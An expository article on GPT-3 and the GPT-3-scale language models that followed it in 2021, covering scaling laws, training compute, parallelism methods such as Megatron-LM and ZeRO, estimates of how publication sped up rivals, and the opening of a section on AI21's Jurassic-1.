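# The rival GPT-3-scale language models of 2021 and how fast they followed

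## GPT-3 and the 2020 advice to build very large models

In May 2020, OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, described its language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable model before it, and could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Over about the next eighteen months, organisations in Israel, South Korea, China, Britain and the United States announced language models of similar or greater size. Many of them also followed OpenAI in using their computing power to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text.

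### Language models and how to measure them

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's models of the time had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their web text. To generate text, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

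The model computes these probabilities through a long chain of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are its parameters, and N is the number of parameters. They start out random. During training, a program runs the model on real text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. D is the number of tokens that pass through the model during training, counting repeats, so it can be larger than the stored corpus, or smaller if some of the corpus goes unused.

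The loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. It is 0.69 when that probability is one half, about 3 when it is one in twenty, and zero when the model is certain. The model's loss on a long text is the average over its tokens, measured in nats. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is in effect the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, against 35.8 for the best earlier model without training on that benchmark. The loss also depends on the vocabulary, so figures based on different sets of tokens are not directly comparable, which matters for models in Korean or Chinese.

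Users care about tasks more than about loss, so developers also run benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Before GPT-3, the usual method was fine-tuning, which continues training on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues kept the model's parameters fixed and changed only the prompt. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot test adds one worked example, and a few-shot test adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls all three in-context learning.

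### GPT-3 itself

GPT-3 is a transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models since 2017. Little about it was new except its size. Brown and colleagues kept the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, except for a change to its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The largest earlier dense model, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion parameters.

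"Dense" means that the model uses all its parameters to process every token. A sparse or mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its parameter count isn't directly comparable. GPT-3's paper mentions "sparse" attention patterns, but these limit which earlier tokens a layer draws on, not which parameters it uses.

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters follow from its number of layers and their width. It has 96 layers, and its width is 12,288, meaning that each token is represented inside the network as a list of 12,288 numbers. Kaplan and colleagues give the parameter count of a transformer with standard proportions as about 12 × layers × width², which for GPT-3 is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion. The tables that convert tokens and their positions into those lists add roughly 0.6 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion.

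OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, using Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. The corpus was larger than that, about 499 billion tokens, because OpenAI did not sample its sources in proportion to their size:

| Source | Passes through the source | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
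| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl (web pages, filtered) | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

GPT-3's training used less than half of the filtered web text but went through Wikipedia more than three times. Counting repeats, the model was trained on 300 billion tokens (D), or about 1.7 tokens per parameter (D/N).

A bug in the filtering left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's training data, and Brown and colleagues reported that retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they measured how the overlap affected the results. They found little effect on most benchmarks and marked or dropped the results for the others.

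GPT-3's few-shot results made its size look necessary. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score was better than that of any fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, a few-shot prompt in fill-in-the-blank form raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. The same prompt lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the family, with 125 million parameters, by almost 20%. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes, and on most tasks the benefit of examples tended to grow with model size. But GPT-3 did little better than chance on ANLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, and on WiC, which asks whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. Still, a company that wanted the few-shot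 ability had reason to think that a model of one or two billion parameters would not have it.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and eventually published its full weights, or trained parameters, as it later recounted in a comment to a US government agency. It kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an API, a service that lets a developer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a completion. OpenAI (2020) opened the API as a private beta on 11 June 2020 and gave three reasons for not releasing the models openly: the API brought in revenue, most organisations could not afford to run such large models, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the service. In September, OpenAI (2020) also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, and Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive. Other customers could still use the API, but it had a waiting list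 until OpenAI (2021) removed it for supported countries on 18 November 2021.

So anyone else who wanted to study the parameters of a model like GPT-3, or run one on their own machines, had to train it from scratch. OpenAI also advertised the API for "virtually any English language task", which left room for competitors in other languages.

### Counting the arithmetic: C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. For a dense model, it depends almost entirely on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D.

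1. To compute its prediction for one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so the forward pass costs about 2N.
2. To learn from the token, the training program works backwards through the network. It computes how the loss would change with each parameter, and also how it would change with each intermediate value, since the earlier layers need that information. Each of the two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N.
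3. One token costs 2N + 4N = 6N, and D tokens cost

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues use the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³. They also express it as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning that a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years.

The formula leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. According to the expressions in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, that part is at most about 1.4% of GPT-3's forward pass, because the model takes in no more than 2,048 tokens at a time. More seriously, the formula leaves out all computation outside the final run, such as trial runs and restarts. C also counts useful operations, not chip-hours, and chips in a large cluster run below their advertised speed.

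What the formula makes plain is the trade-off. With a fixed budget C, doubling the model means halving the text.

### Kaplan's prescription

Kaplan and colleagues had asked in January 2020 how to make that trade. All ten were also co-authors of the GPT-3 paper, published four months later.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports on many transformers, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The parameter counts exclude the embedding tables, which makes little difference for large models. The loss fell along smooth power laws. With ample data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and this held over several orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters had losses within a few per cent of each other.

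For the budget question they tracked the loss of each model throughout its training and looked, at each level of compute, for the size that had reached the lowest loss. After a correction for batch size (the number of tokens that the model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next) the best size followed

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}.$$

The exponents have to add up to 1 because compute (C) is proportional to model size (N) times training tokens (D). With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times larger and train on 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times as many tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures people usually quote, 5.5 and 1.8, and replaces the rule with equal growth in both. With a thousand times the compute, the 2020 exponents give a model about 155 times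 larger but only six or seven times as much text.

Even that extra text did not have to make training much longer. Kaplan and colleagues assigned 0.24 of the 0.27 exponent to larger batches, which many chips can process in parallel, and 0.03 to additional steps, which have to run one after another. This advice suited organisations that could afford more chips and did not want to wait years.

It was also advice to stop training early, and the reason is worth following. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps was close to a sum of two terms:

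$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

Here N_c and S_c are constants from the fit. The first term is the converged loss, which the model would reach if training went on forever. The second is the extra loss that remains when training stops. Making the model 1% larger and the run 1% shorter leaves the compute about the same, but shrinks the first term by 0.077% and increases the second by 0.76%. This lowers the total loss as long as the second term is less than about a tenth of the first (0.077 / 0.76 ≈ 0.10). In a run that has nearly converged, the second term is far below that threshold, so a larger model trained with the same compute would have reached a lower loss. It is best to stop training when the loss is still about 10% above its converged value. The full derivation, which lets the batch size vary, gives the same 10%.

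Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Researchers had usually trained models until the loss was within a few per cent of its value at convergence. Taking 2% as typical, Kaplan's team calculated that a compute-efficient run would reach the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute.

Under a fixed compute budget, the case for very large models is that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The individual power laws seem to favor more data instead. Loss falls with data at an exponent of 0.095 and with parameters at only 0.076, so doubling the data lowers it more, an oddity that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. But the data law comes from training a model on each dataset until its test loss stopped falling, regardless of compute, so it doesn't show how best to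 spend a fixed budget.

Two qualifications in the paper got less attention than the exponents. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, so developers could build a good deal smaller than the best size with little extra compute. The calculation also covers only training, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model needs less compute each time somebody uses it.

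### From the prescription to GPT-3 and its rivals

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI cite the rule as the reason they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They compare the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. Each took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, but RoBERTa-Large was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the GPT-3 version on only 300 billion.

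By Kaplan's formula, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was smaller than ideal for its compute budget. The formula puts the best size at about 1.3 billion × C^0.73 parameters, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3's budget, that gives 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their trends could not all continue, because the loss they predicted from compute would eventually fall below what the small amount of training data could support. They expected this to happen near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and GPT-3 used more than a third of that.

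The results nevertheless seemed to confirm the advice to build very large models. Brown and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute. This showed that increasing scale still improved performance, but they had not tested how to divide GPT-3's compute between model size and data. All eight of their models trained on 300 billion tokens, and none of the smaller ones was trained on more text to match GPT-3's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues observed that many of the large models after GPT-3 trained on about the same number of tokens.

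*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay written in response to GPT-3, argued that far larger models were affordable and worth building, but considered it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, much less start an "arms race". That forecast soon proved wrong. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs built Jurassic-1, and Naver, the company behind South Korea's largest search engine, built HyperCLOVA. In China, Huawei led the work on PanGu-alpha, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing, announced Wu Dao 2.0. DeepMind, a British laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company, built Gopher. The American companies Microsoft and Nvidia, a chipmaker, trained Megatron-Turing NLG together. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who worked together online and had no real home country, made models that anyone could download.

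## What OpenAI's papers and open training code gave to followers

OpenAI's mid-2020 paper on GPT-3 described most of the model's design but explained almost nothing about how to run the training across hundreds or thousands of chips. Several followers got that from code that Nvidia and Microsoft had made public.

### What the GPT-3 paper disclosed and left out

Brown and colleagues printed the dimensions and training settings of all eight models in the GPT-3 family. These are four of them:

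| Parameters | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.5 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 24 | 1 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 40 | 2 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 96 | 3.2 million | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Attention heads are separate attention calculations that run side by side within a layer. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too high, training can become unstable, and a team that can afford only one full run can't find the right value by trial and error. The table gave followers working values. It also showed that larger models used larger batches and lower learning rates, a pattern followers could use for sizes in between. Naver's paper on HyperCLOVA, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*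 (2021), describes models with GPT-3's architecture and sizes interpolated between its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions.

The appendices give the rest of the training schedule. OpenAI raised the learning rate steadily over the first 375 million tokens, lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by 260 billion tokens, and held it there until training ended. Batches started at 32,000 tokens and grew to full size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens, depending on the model.

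OpenAI also explained how it had reduced 45 TB of compressed web text to 570 GB. It trained a simple classifier to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw web pages, and gave every page a score between 0 and 1. It then kept pages at random, and under the published formula a page with score *s* had a (2 − *s*)⁻⁹ probability of being kept. That formula keeps every page that scores 1, about 42% of those that score 0.9, and one in 512 of those that score 0. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which shrank the data by another 10% on average.

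OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights or training code. The GPT-3 paper describes Books1 and Books2, which made up 16% of the training mix, only as "two internet-based books corpora". It covers parallelism in a couple of sentences, which state that OpenAI split the model both within each matrix multiplication and across layers. The list of contributions at the end credits named staff with the strategy for splitting the model, memory optimizations for 16-bit training, fast low-level code for the chips and tuning the clusters, but the paper describes none of this work in enough detail to copy.

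### Why GPT-3 does not fit on one chip

Developers train language models on GPUs, chips that were first made for graphics and perform many multiplications at once. Each GPU has its own memory, and the most available on one in 2021 was 80 GB, on a version of Nvidia's A100.

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what this memory has to hold when a developer trains with Adam, the method OpenAI used to update GPT-3's parameters. For each parameter there are:

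- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, as a 16-bit number;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which measures how the loss changes with that parameter;
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter, since many updates are too small to register in 16 bits;
- 4 bytes for a running average of the gradient;
- 4 bytes for a running average of the squared gradient, which Adam uses to scale the update.

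The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 175 billion parameters needs 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 of the 80 GB GPUs. The 16-bit weights alone take 350 GB.

The GPUs also have to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass will need. These can take up more memory than the parameters. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model the size of GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 sequences. Developers usually keep only some of the activations and recompute the others, which here cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds 33% to the computation.

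Even a GPU with enough memory would be far too slow. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a single V100 would take about 288 years to train GPT-3. Developers therefore have to divide both the memory and the work across many GPUs, which they do in four main ways.

### Data parallelism

With data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and works on a different share of the batch. At the end of each step, the GPUs average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. They average with an "all-reduce", which adds up numbers from many GPUs and gives all of them the result. For a model with N parameters, each GPU moves about 2N numbers per step. It moves N to add up the gradients, with each GPU summing one slice, and another N to share the finished slices.

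With ordinary data parallelism, GPUs lose little time combining their gradients because they do it only once per batch. But the method saves no memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that it ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB GPUs. It also can't use more GPUs than there are sequences in a batch. For GPT-3, that limit is about 1,560 GPUs, since its batch of 3.2 million tokens is divided into sequences of 2,048 tokens.

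### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across GPUs. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this for transformers with very few exchanges between the GPUs.

One part of each layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function (GeLU) and multiplies the result by a matrix B. With two GPUs, each takes half the columns of A and the matching half of the rows of B:

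$$Y_1 = \mathrm{GeLU}(XA_1), \qquad Y_2 = \mathrm{GeLU}(XA_2), \qquad Z = Y_1B_1 + Y_2B_2.$$

The GPUs work independently until the final sum. If A were split by rows, each GPU would have only a partial sum for each input to the GeLU. The GPUs would have to add these partial sums before applying the GeLU, since the GeLU of a sum isn't the sum of the GeLUs. The attention part is easier to divide because its heads are independent and each GPU can take some of them. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

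These exchanges are frequent and large, and the GPUs must wait for them to finish. For one sequence, the output of a GPT-3 layer is 2,048 × 12,288 numbers, or about 50 MB in 16 bits. An eight-way split makes each GPU move seven times that, about 350 MB, per layer for each sequence, according to the formula of Narayanan and colleagues. Links between GPUs in the same server are fast enough for this, but connections between servers are much slower. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers in this way, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

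### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or group of GPUs a run of consecutive layers. Each stage passes only its output, the 50 MB per sequence, to the next, so slower links are sufficient.

The cost here is idle time. At the start of a batch, the last stage has nothing to do until data has come through all the others, and at the end the stages run dry one after another. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle time as a fraction of the ideal computing time is

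$$\frac{p-1}{m}.$$

Narayanan and colleagues tested a model with GPT-3's dimensions. Each copy took up 96 GPUs, divided into 12 stages of eight, with tensor parallelism inside each stage. On 384 GPUs, each of the four copies processed 384 of the batch's 1,536 sequences, one at a time, so the formula gives 11/384, or about 3% idle time. On 1,536 GPUs, each of the 16 copies processed only 96 sequences, so the idle time rises to 11/96, or about 11%. The measured speed fell from 153 to 141 teraFLOP/s (10¹² operations per second) per GPU, a drop of 8%, which is about what the formula predicts.

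More microbatches mean less waiting, but a stage that runs all its forward passes first has to store activations for every microbatch. Narayanan and colleagues alternated forward and backward passes, so that no stage holds activations for more microbatches than there are stages in the pipeline. They also gave each GPU several separate chunks of layers instead of one continuous run. With v chunks per GPU, idle time falls by a factor of v and communication grows by the same factor. In their tests, splitting the layers this way raised throughput by about 10%.

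### Optimizer sharding

Rajbhandari and colleagues started from the waste in data parallelism, where every GPU stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. Their method, ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), divides these bytes among the GPUs, so that each looks after one slice. Developers can choose how much to divide. For a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, the formulas in the paper give:

| Divided among the GPUs | Memory per GPU, without activations | Numbers moved per step |
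|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,800 GB | 2N |
| Adam's averages and the 32-bit copy | 702 GB | 2N |
| The same, plus gradients | 352 GB | 2N |
| The same, plus 16-bit parameters | 2.7 GB | 3N |

Dividing the gradients adds no communication. Each GPU collects the summed gradients for its own slice only (N numbers), updates that slice, and sends the new parameters to the other GPUs (another N). Dividing the parameters too raises the total to 3N, because each GPU has to fetch every layer's weights just before using them, in both the forward and backward passes. Without tensor or pipeline parallelism, a 175-billion-parameter model fits on 80 GB GPUs only if the parameters are divided.

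The extra traffic slows training most when many GPUs share a fixed batch, because each GPU then does little computation for every set of weights it fetches. On 384 GPUs, Narayanan and colleagues measured 144 teraFLOP/s per GPU for fully divided ZeRO and 153 for their own combination of methods. On 1,536 GPUs, ZeRO fell to 44 and their combination to 141. At those rates, training GPT-3 would take 74 days with ZeRO and 23 with their combination. Most of the team worked at Nvidia, and they were testing their own system. They ran ZeRO without tensor parallelism but acknowledged that adding it might help.

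### Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed

Nvidia published the Megatron-LM code in September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper. It needed only a few additions to the open-source library PyTorch, while earlier systems had required special compilers. Shoeybi and colleagues used it to train a GPT-2-like model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100 GPUs, with eight-way tensor parallelism and 64-way data parallelism. The cluster sustained 15.1 petaFLOP/s, or 76% of what 512 GPUs would reach if each ran as fast as one GPU on its own.

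ZeRO became part of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's open-source training library. Microsoft used it to train the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, and Rajbhandari and colleagues reported that with tensor parallelism it could also run models of 170 billion parameters efficiently. They planned to release the code behind these results by the end of May 2020, the month OpenAI published GPT-3. The problem of fitting a model of GPT-3's size into memory was therefore nearly solved in public research before most people knew such a model existed.

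Narayanan and colleagues filled most of the remaining gap in April 2021, when they added their combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism to Megatron-LM. They recommended using tensor parallelism within a server, adding pipeline parallelism across servers until the model fits, and using data parallelism for the remaining GPUs. With this arrangement, a trillion-parameter model ran at 502 petaFLOP/s on 3,072 A100s, or 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which is 52% of the theoretical peak.

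For GPT-3 itself, they measured 140 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 1,024 A100s and estimated the training time as

$$\frac{8ND}{\text{GPUs} \times \text{speed}} = \frac{8 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9)}{1{,}024 \times (140 \times 10^{12})} \approx 34 \text{ days}.$$

The factor is 8 instead of the usual 6 because recomputing activations adds a second forward pass. The reported speeds include this repeated work. Excluding it lowers GPU utilization in the GPT-3 example from 45% of peak to about 34%. The 34-day figure is a projection from measured speed and doesn't allow for crashes or restarts.

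Megatron-LM's code was still a useful baseline in 2024. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes training on as many as 12,288 GPUs, compares its system with Megatron-LM and reports a speed-up of at most 1.34 times on a 175-billion-parameter model.

### Which rivals used the open code

Ben Cottier catalogued the software behind many of these models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Naver's paper identifies the software behind HyperCLOVA, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) names that model's software in its title.

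| Dense model | Developer | Training software |
|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | Megatron-LM |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners | MindSpore |
| Gopher | DeepMind | JAX and Haiku |

The open code mattered most to AI21 Labs, Naver and EleutherAI, which built on software from other organisations. Microsoft and Nvidia used their own tools. Huawei trained its models with MindSpore, and DeepMind used JAX and Haiku. Neither used Megatron-LM, but their tools were also open source.

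Accounts differ on how much easier the code made things. A graduate student at Brown University who had replicated GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high-school student could do the same with the Megatron code and enough money. Cottier thinks the same reasoning applies to GPT-3 after the 2021 update. But Sid Black, lead author on *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which describes EleutherAI's largest model, told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend. He also called Megatron-LM "really fast" and was glad to have both tools.

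Black's account applies better to GPT-3 than the student's, which was about a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model's parameters, gradients and optimizer state took up 24 GB, which nearly fit on one GPU of the time. At 175 billion parameters, a team has to combine several kinds of parallelism, and Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed. The open code spared a team from inventing these methods, but the team still needed people who understood them and could find out why a run had failed. Rethink Priorities estimates that the core team for a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more.

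### Publicity

OpenAI did little to promote the GPT-3 paper, releasing it on 28 May 2020 without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Shevlane, who interviewed OpenAI staff, found that they had written the paper to avoid hype. This seemed to work at first, as Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak until 11 July. Searches then rose sharply and peaked in the week of 19 July, after early users of OpenAI's API had begun posting demonstrations on Twitter. The most popular demonstrations showed GPT-3 writing software.

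Most people learned about GPT-3 from the product. As a share of each country's Google searches, interest was highest in China, about three times the level in South Korea and about nine times the level in the United States. The Chinese figure deserves little weight because Google is blocked on the mainland and its users there aren't typical.

Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up GPT-3-like models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. The ranking is a judgement, and Cottier says he is very uncertain whether the excitement changed any particular leading developer's plans. It is still plausible, because the tools could only help an organisation that had already decided to spend millions of dollars on a language model, and the demonstrations gave executives who would never read a technical paper a reason to spend that money.

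### How much sooner the rivals came

Cottier tried to put numbers on OpenAI's influence, starting with how surprising GPT-3 was. He estimates that it arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three estimates:

- Extrapolating the average growth in training compute in several ways, he found that a model with GPT-3's compute was due about 25 months later than it came. He gave this a weight of 30%, because the largest models always run ahead of the average.
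- Models with ten times the compute of the trend were fairly common. Allowing for that, GPT-3 was only about 2 months early. This got 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large language models told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This got 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months. The three inputs range from 2 to 25 months and two of them come from the same data, so the interval is probably too narrow, as Cottier points out.

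He then estimated that GPT-3 had accelerated DeepMind and Google by 6 months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and lowered the figure, partly because interest in large language models had been growing at the top laboratories since 2018. A former Google engineer, Iulia Turc, had also told him that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what either company had been planning. Rethink Priorities reuses this estimate and interval for the time another developer would have needed to reach GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither, so its figure is not independent support.

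The best direct testimony is from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and was the last author of the Gopher paper. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, months before the GPT-3 paper, because it wanted to use them in alignment research, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". On this account, OpenAI sped up an existing project, which is more consistent with a speedup of months than of years.

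DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, the data and the computing power. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked evidence of how useful large language models were and how predictably they improved with size, and OpenAI's papers supplied it. There is little sign that anyone else was about to publish the same result. No other developer announced a model with comparable training compute for about a year, which was long enough to start and finish a project after reading the GPT-3 paper.

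OpenAI may have understood the effect of publishing. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by months, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence. Rethink Priorities estimates that the GPT-3 paper was delayed by about four months and DeepMind's Gopher paper by about nine.

### The diffusion cascade

Cottier calls the wider process a "diffusion cascade". One developer has a model that it keeps to itself. Other people publish things that help to build such a model, and each publication makes the next one easier, until somebody has the whole set. He rated the contributions on a scale of 1 to 5:

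| Published material | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source training tools | 5 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Methods and settings spread over many papers | 4 | Narayanan and colleagues on parallelism |
| Smaller models with open weights | 3 | GPT-2 |
| Open datasets | 3 | The Pile, which EleutherAI assembled |

Smaller models are less useful to followers because a developer who wants a larger model still has to train it from scratch. Papers also usually give the architecture, so a small model's weights add little to what followers already know.

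Teams that followed GPT-3 built on OpenAI's published designs and on one another's code. Nvidia built Megatron-LM to train larger versions of GPT-2. After OpenAI published GPT-3's dimensions, Narayanan and colleagues used them to test and tune the code. They also tested a model with 529.6 billion parameters, the size that Microsoft and Nvidia chose for Megatron-Turing NLG. Naver combined OpenAI's design with Nvidia's code for HyperCLOVA. Black and colleagues at EleutherAI modified the same code for GPT-NeoX-20B and released their version with the model's weights, so other teams could build on both.

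OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights affected what its followers built but did not stop them, because they did not need the weights. Cottier counts nine GPT-3-like models from before May 2022, none of which was explicitly meant to replicate GPT-3. Their developers changed the language, the vocabulary or the size, which made the product more useful or the paper more publishable. None of the nine had widely available weights either. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Rethink Priorities attributes the long wait mainly to the cost of computing power, and secondly to the shortage of people who could train such a model.

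## Jurassic-1, a startup's GPT-3-scale model sold through an API

Jurassic-1 is nearly a copy of GPT-3, with two design changes. AI21 Labs, a startup in Tel Aviv, released it in August 2021 in two sizes, J1-Jumbo with 178 billion parameters and J1-Large with 7.5 billion. Anyone could sign up and use either one, while OpenAI still had a waiting list.

### Training on a startup's budget

Amnon Shashua, the chief executive of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, founded AI21 in 2017 with the Stanford professor Yoav Shoham and the entrepreneur Ori Goshen. Its first product was Wordtune, a writing aid that suggests ways to rephrase a sentence. When Jurassic-1 came out, the company had about 40 employees and had raised $34.5 million, according to VentureBeat. That money had to pay for Wordtune and salaries as well as the training run.

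AI21 trained the models on a public cloud service that it did not name. *Jurassic-1*, the company's white paper by Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, reports using more than 800 GPUs "over many months". At the speed that Narayanan and colleagues measured for GPT-3 on Nvidia's A100s, 800 GPUs would need only about 44 days. AI21 did not name its chips, and slower ones may explain some of the difference. The paper also mentions hardware failures, numerical overflows and parallelism problems that needed solutions beyond packages such as DeepSpeed.

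AI21 took Jumbo's training settings from the GPT-3 paper. It used the same peak learning rate and batch size, and increased both gradually at the start of training, as OpenAI had. It also trained Jumbo on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, from public sources that included Wikipedia, news sites, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and a collection of film subtitles. AI21 tried to partly match the mix in OpenAI's corpus. By the 6ND rule, the run took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% more than GPT-3's.

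### Fewer but wider layers

| | GPT-3 | J1-Jumbo |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 76 |
| Width | 12,288 | 13,824 |
| Attention heads per layer | 96 | 96 |
| Vocabulary | about 50,000 | about 256,000 |
| Parameters in the layers | 173.9 billion | 174.3 billion |
| Parameters in the embedding tables | 0.6 billion | 3.6 billion |

The parameter counts for the layers are again calculated as 12 × layers × width². Jumbo has 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3, which made it the larger model in press reports, but almost all of the difference comes from its larger token embedding table.

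Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the shape of a transformer hardly matters. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, and AI21 designed Jumbo according to their theory. Shashua was one of the paper's five authors, and another, Or Sharir, later co-wrote the Jurassic-1 white paper.

Levine and colleagues studied how well a network can relate one half of its input to the other. Suppose we split the input positions into two halves, A and B, and write the network's output as a sum of products, each a function of A alone times a function of B alone. The separation rank, R, is the smallest number of products needed. If R is 1, the network can't represent whether the two halves fit together. A higher R allows more complicated dependence between them.

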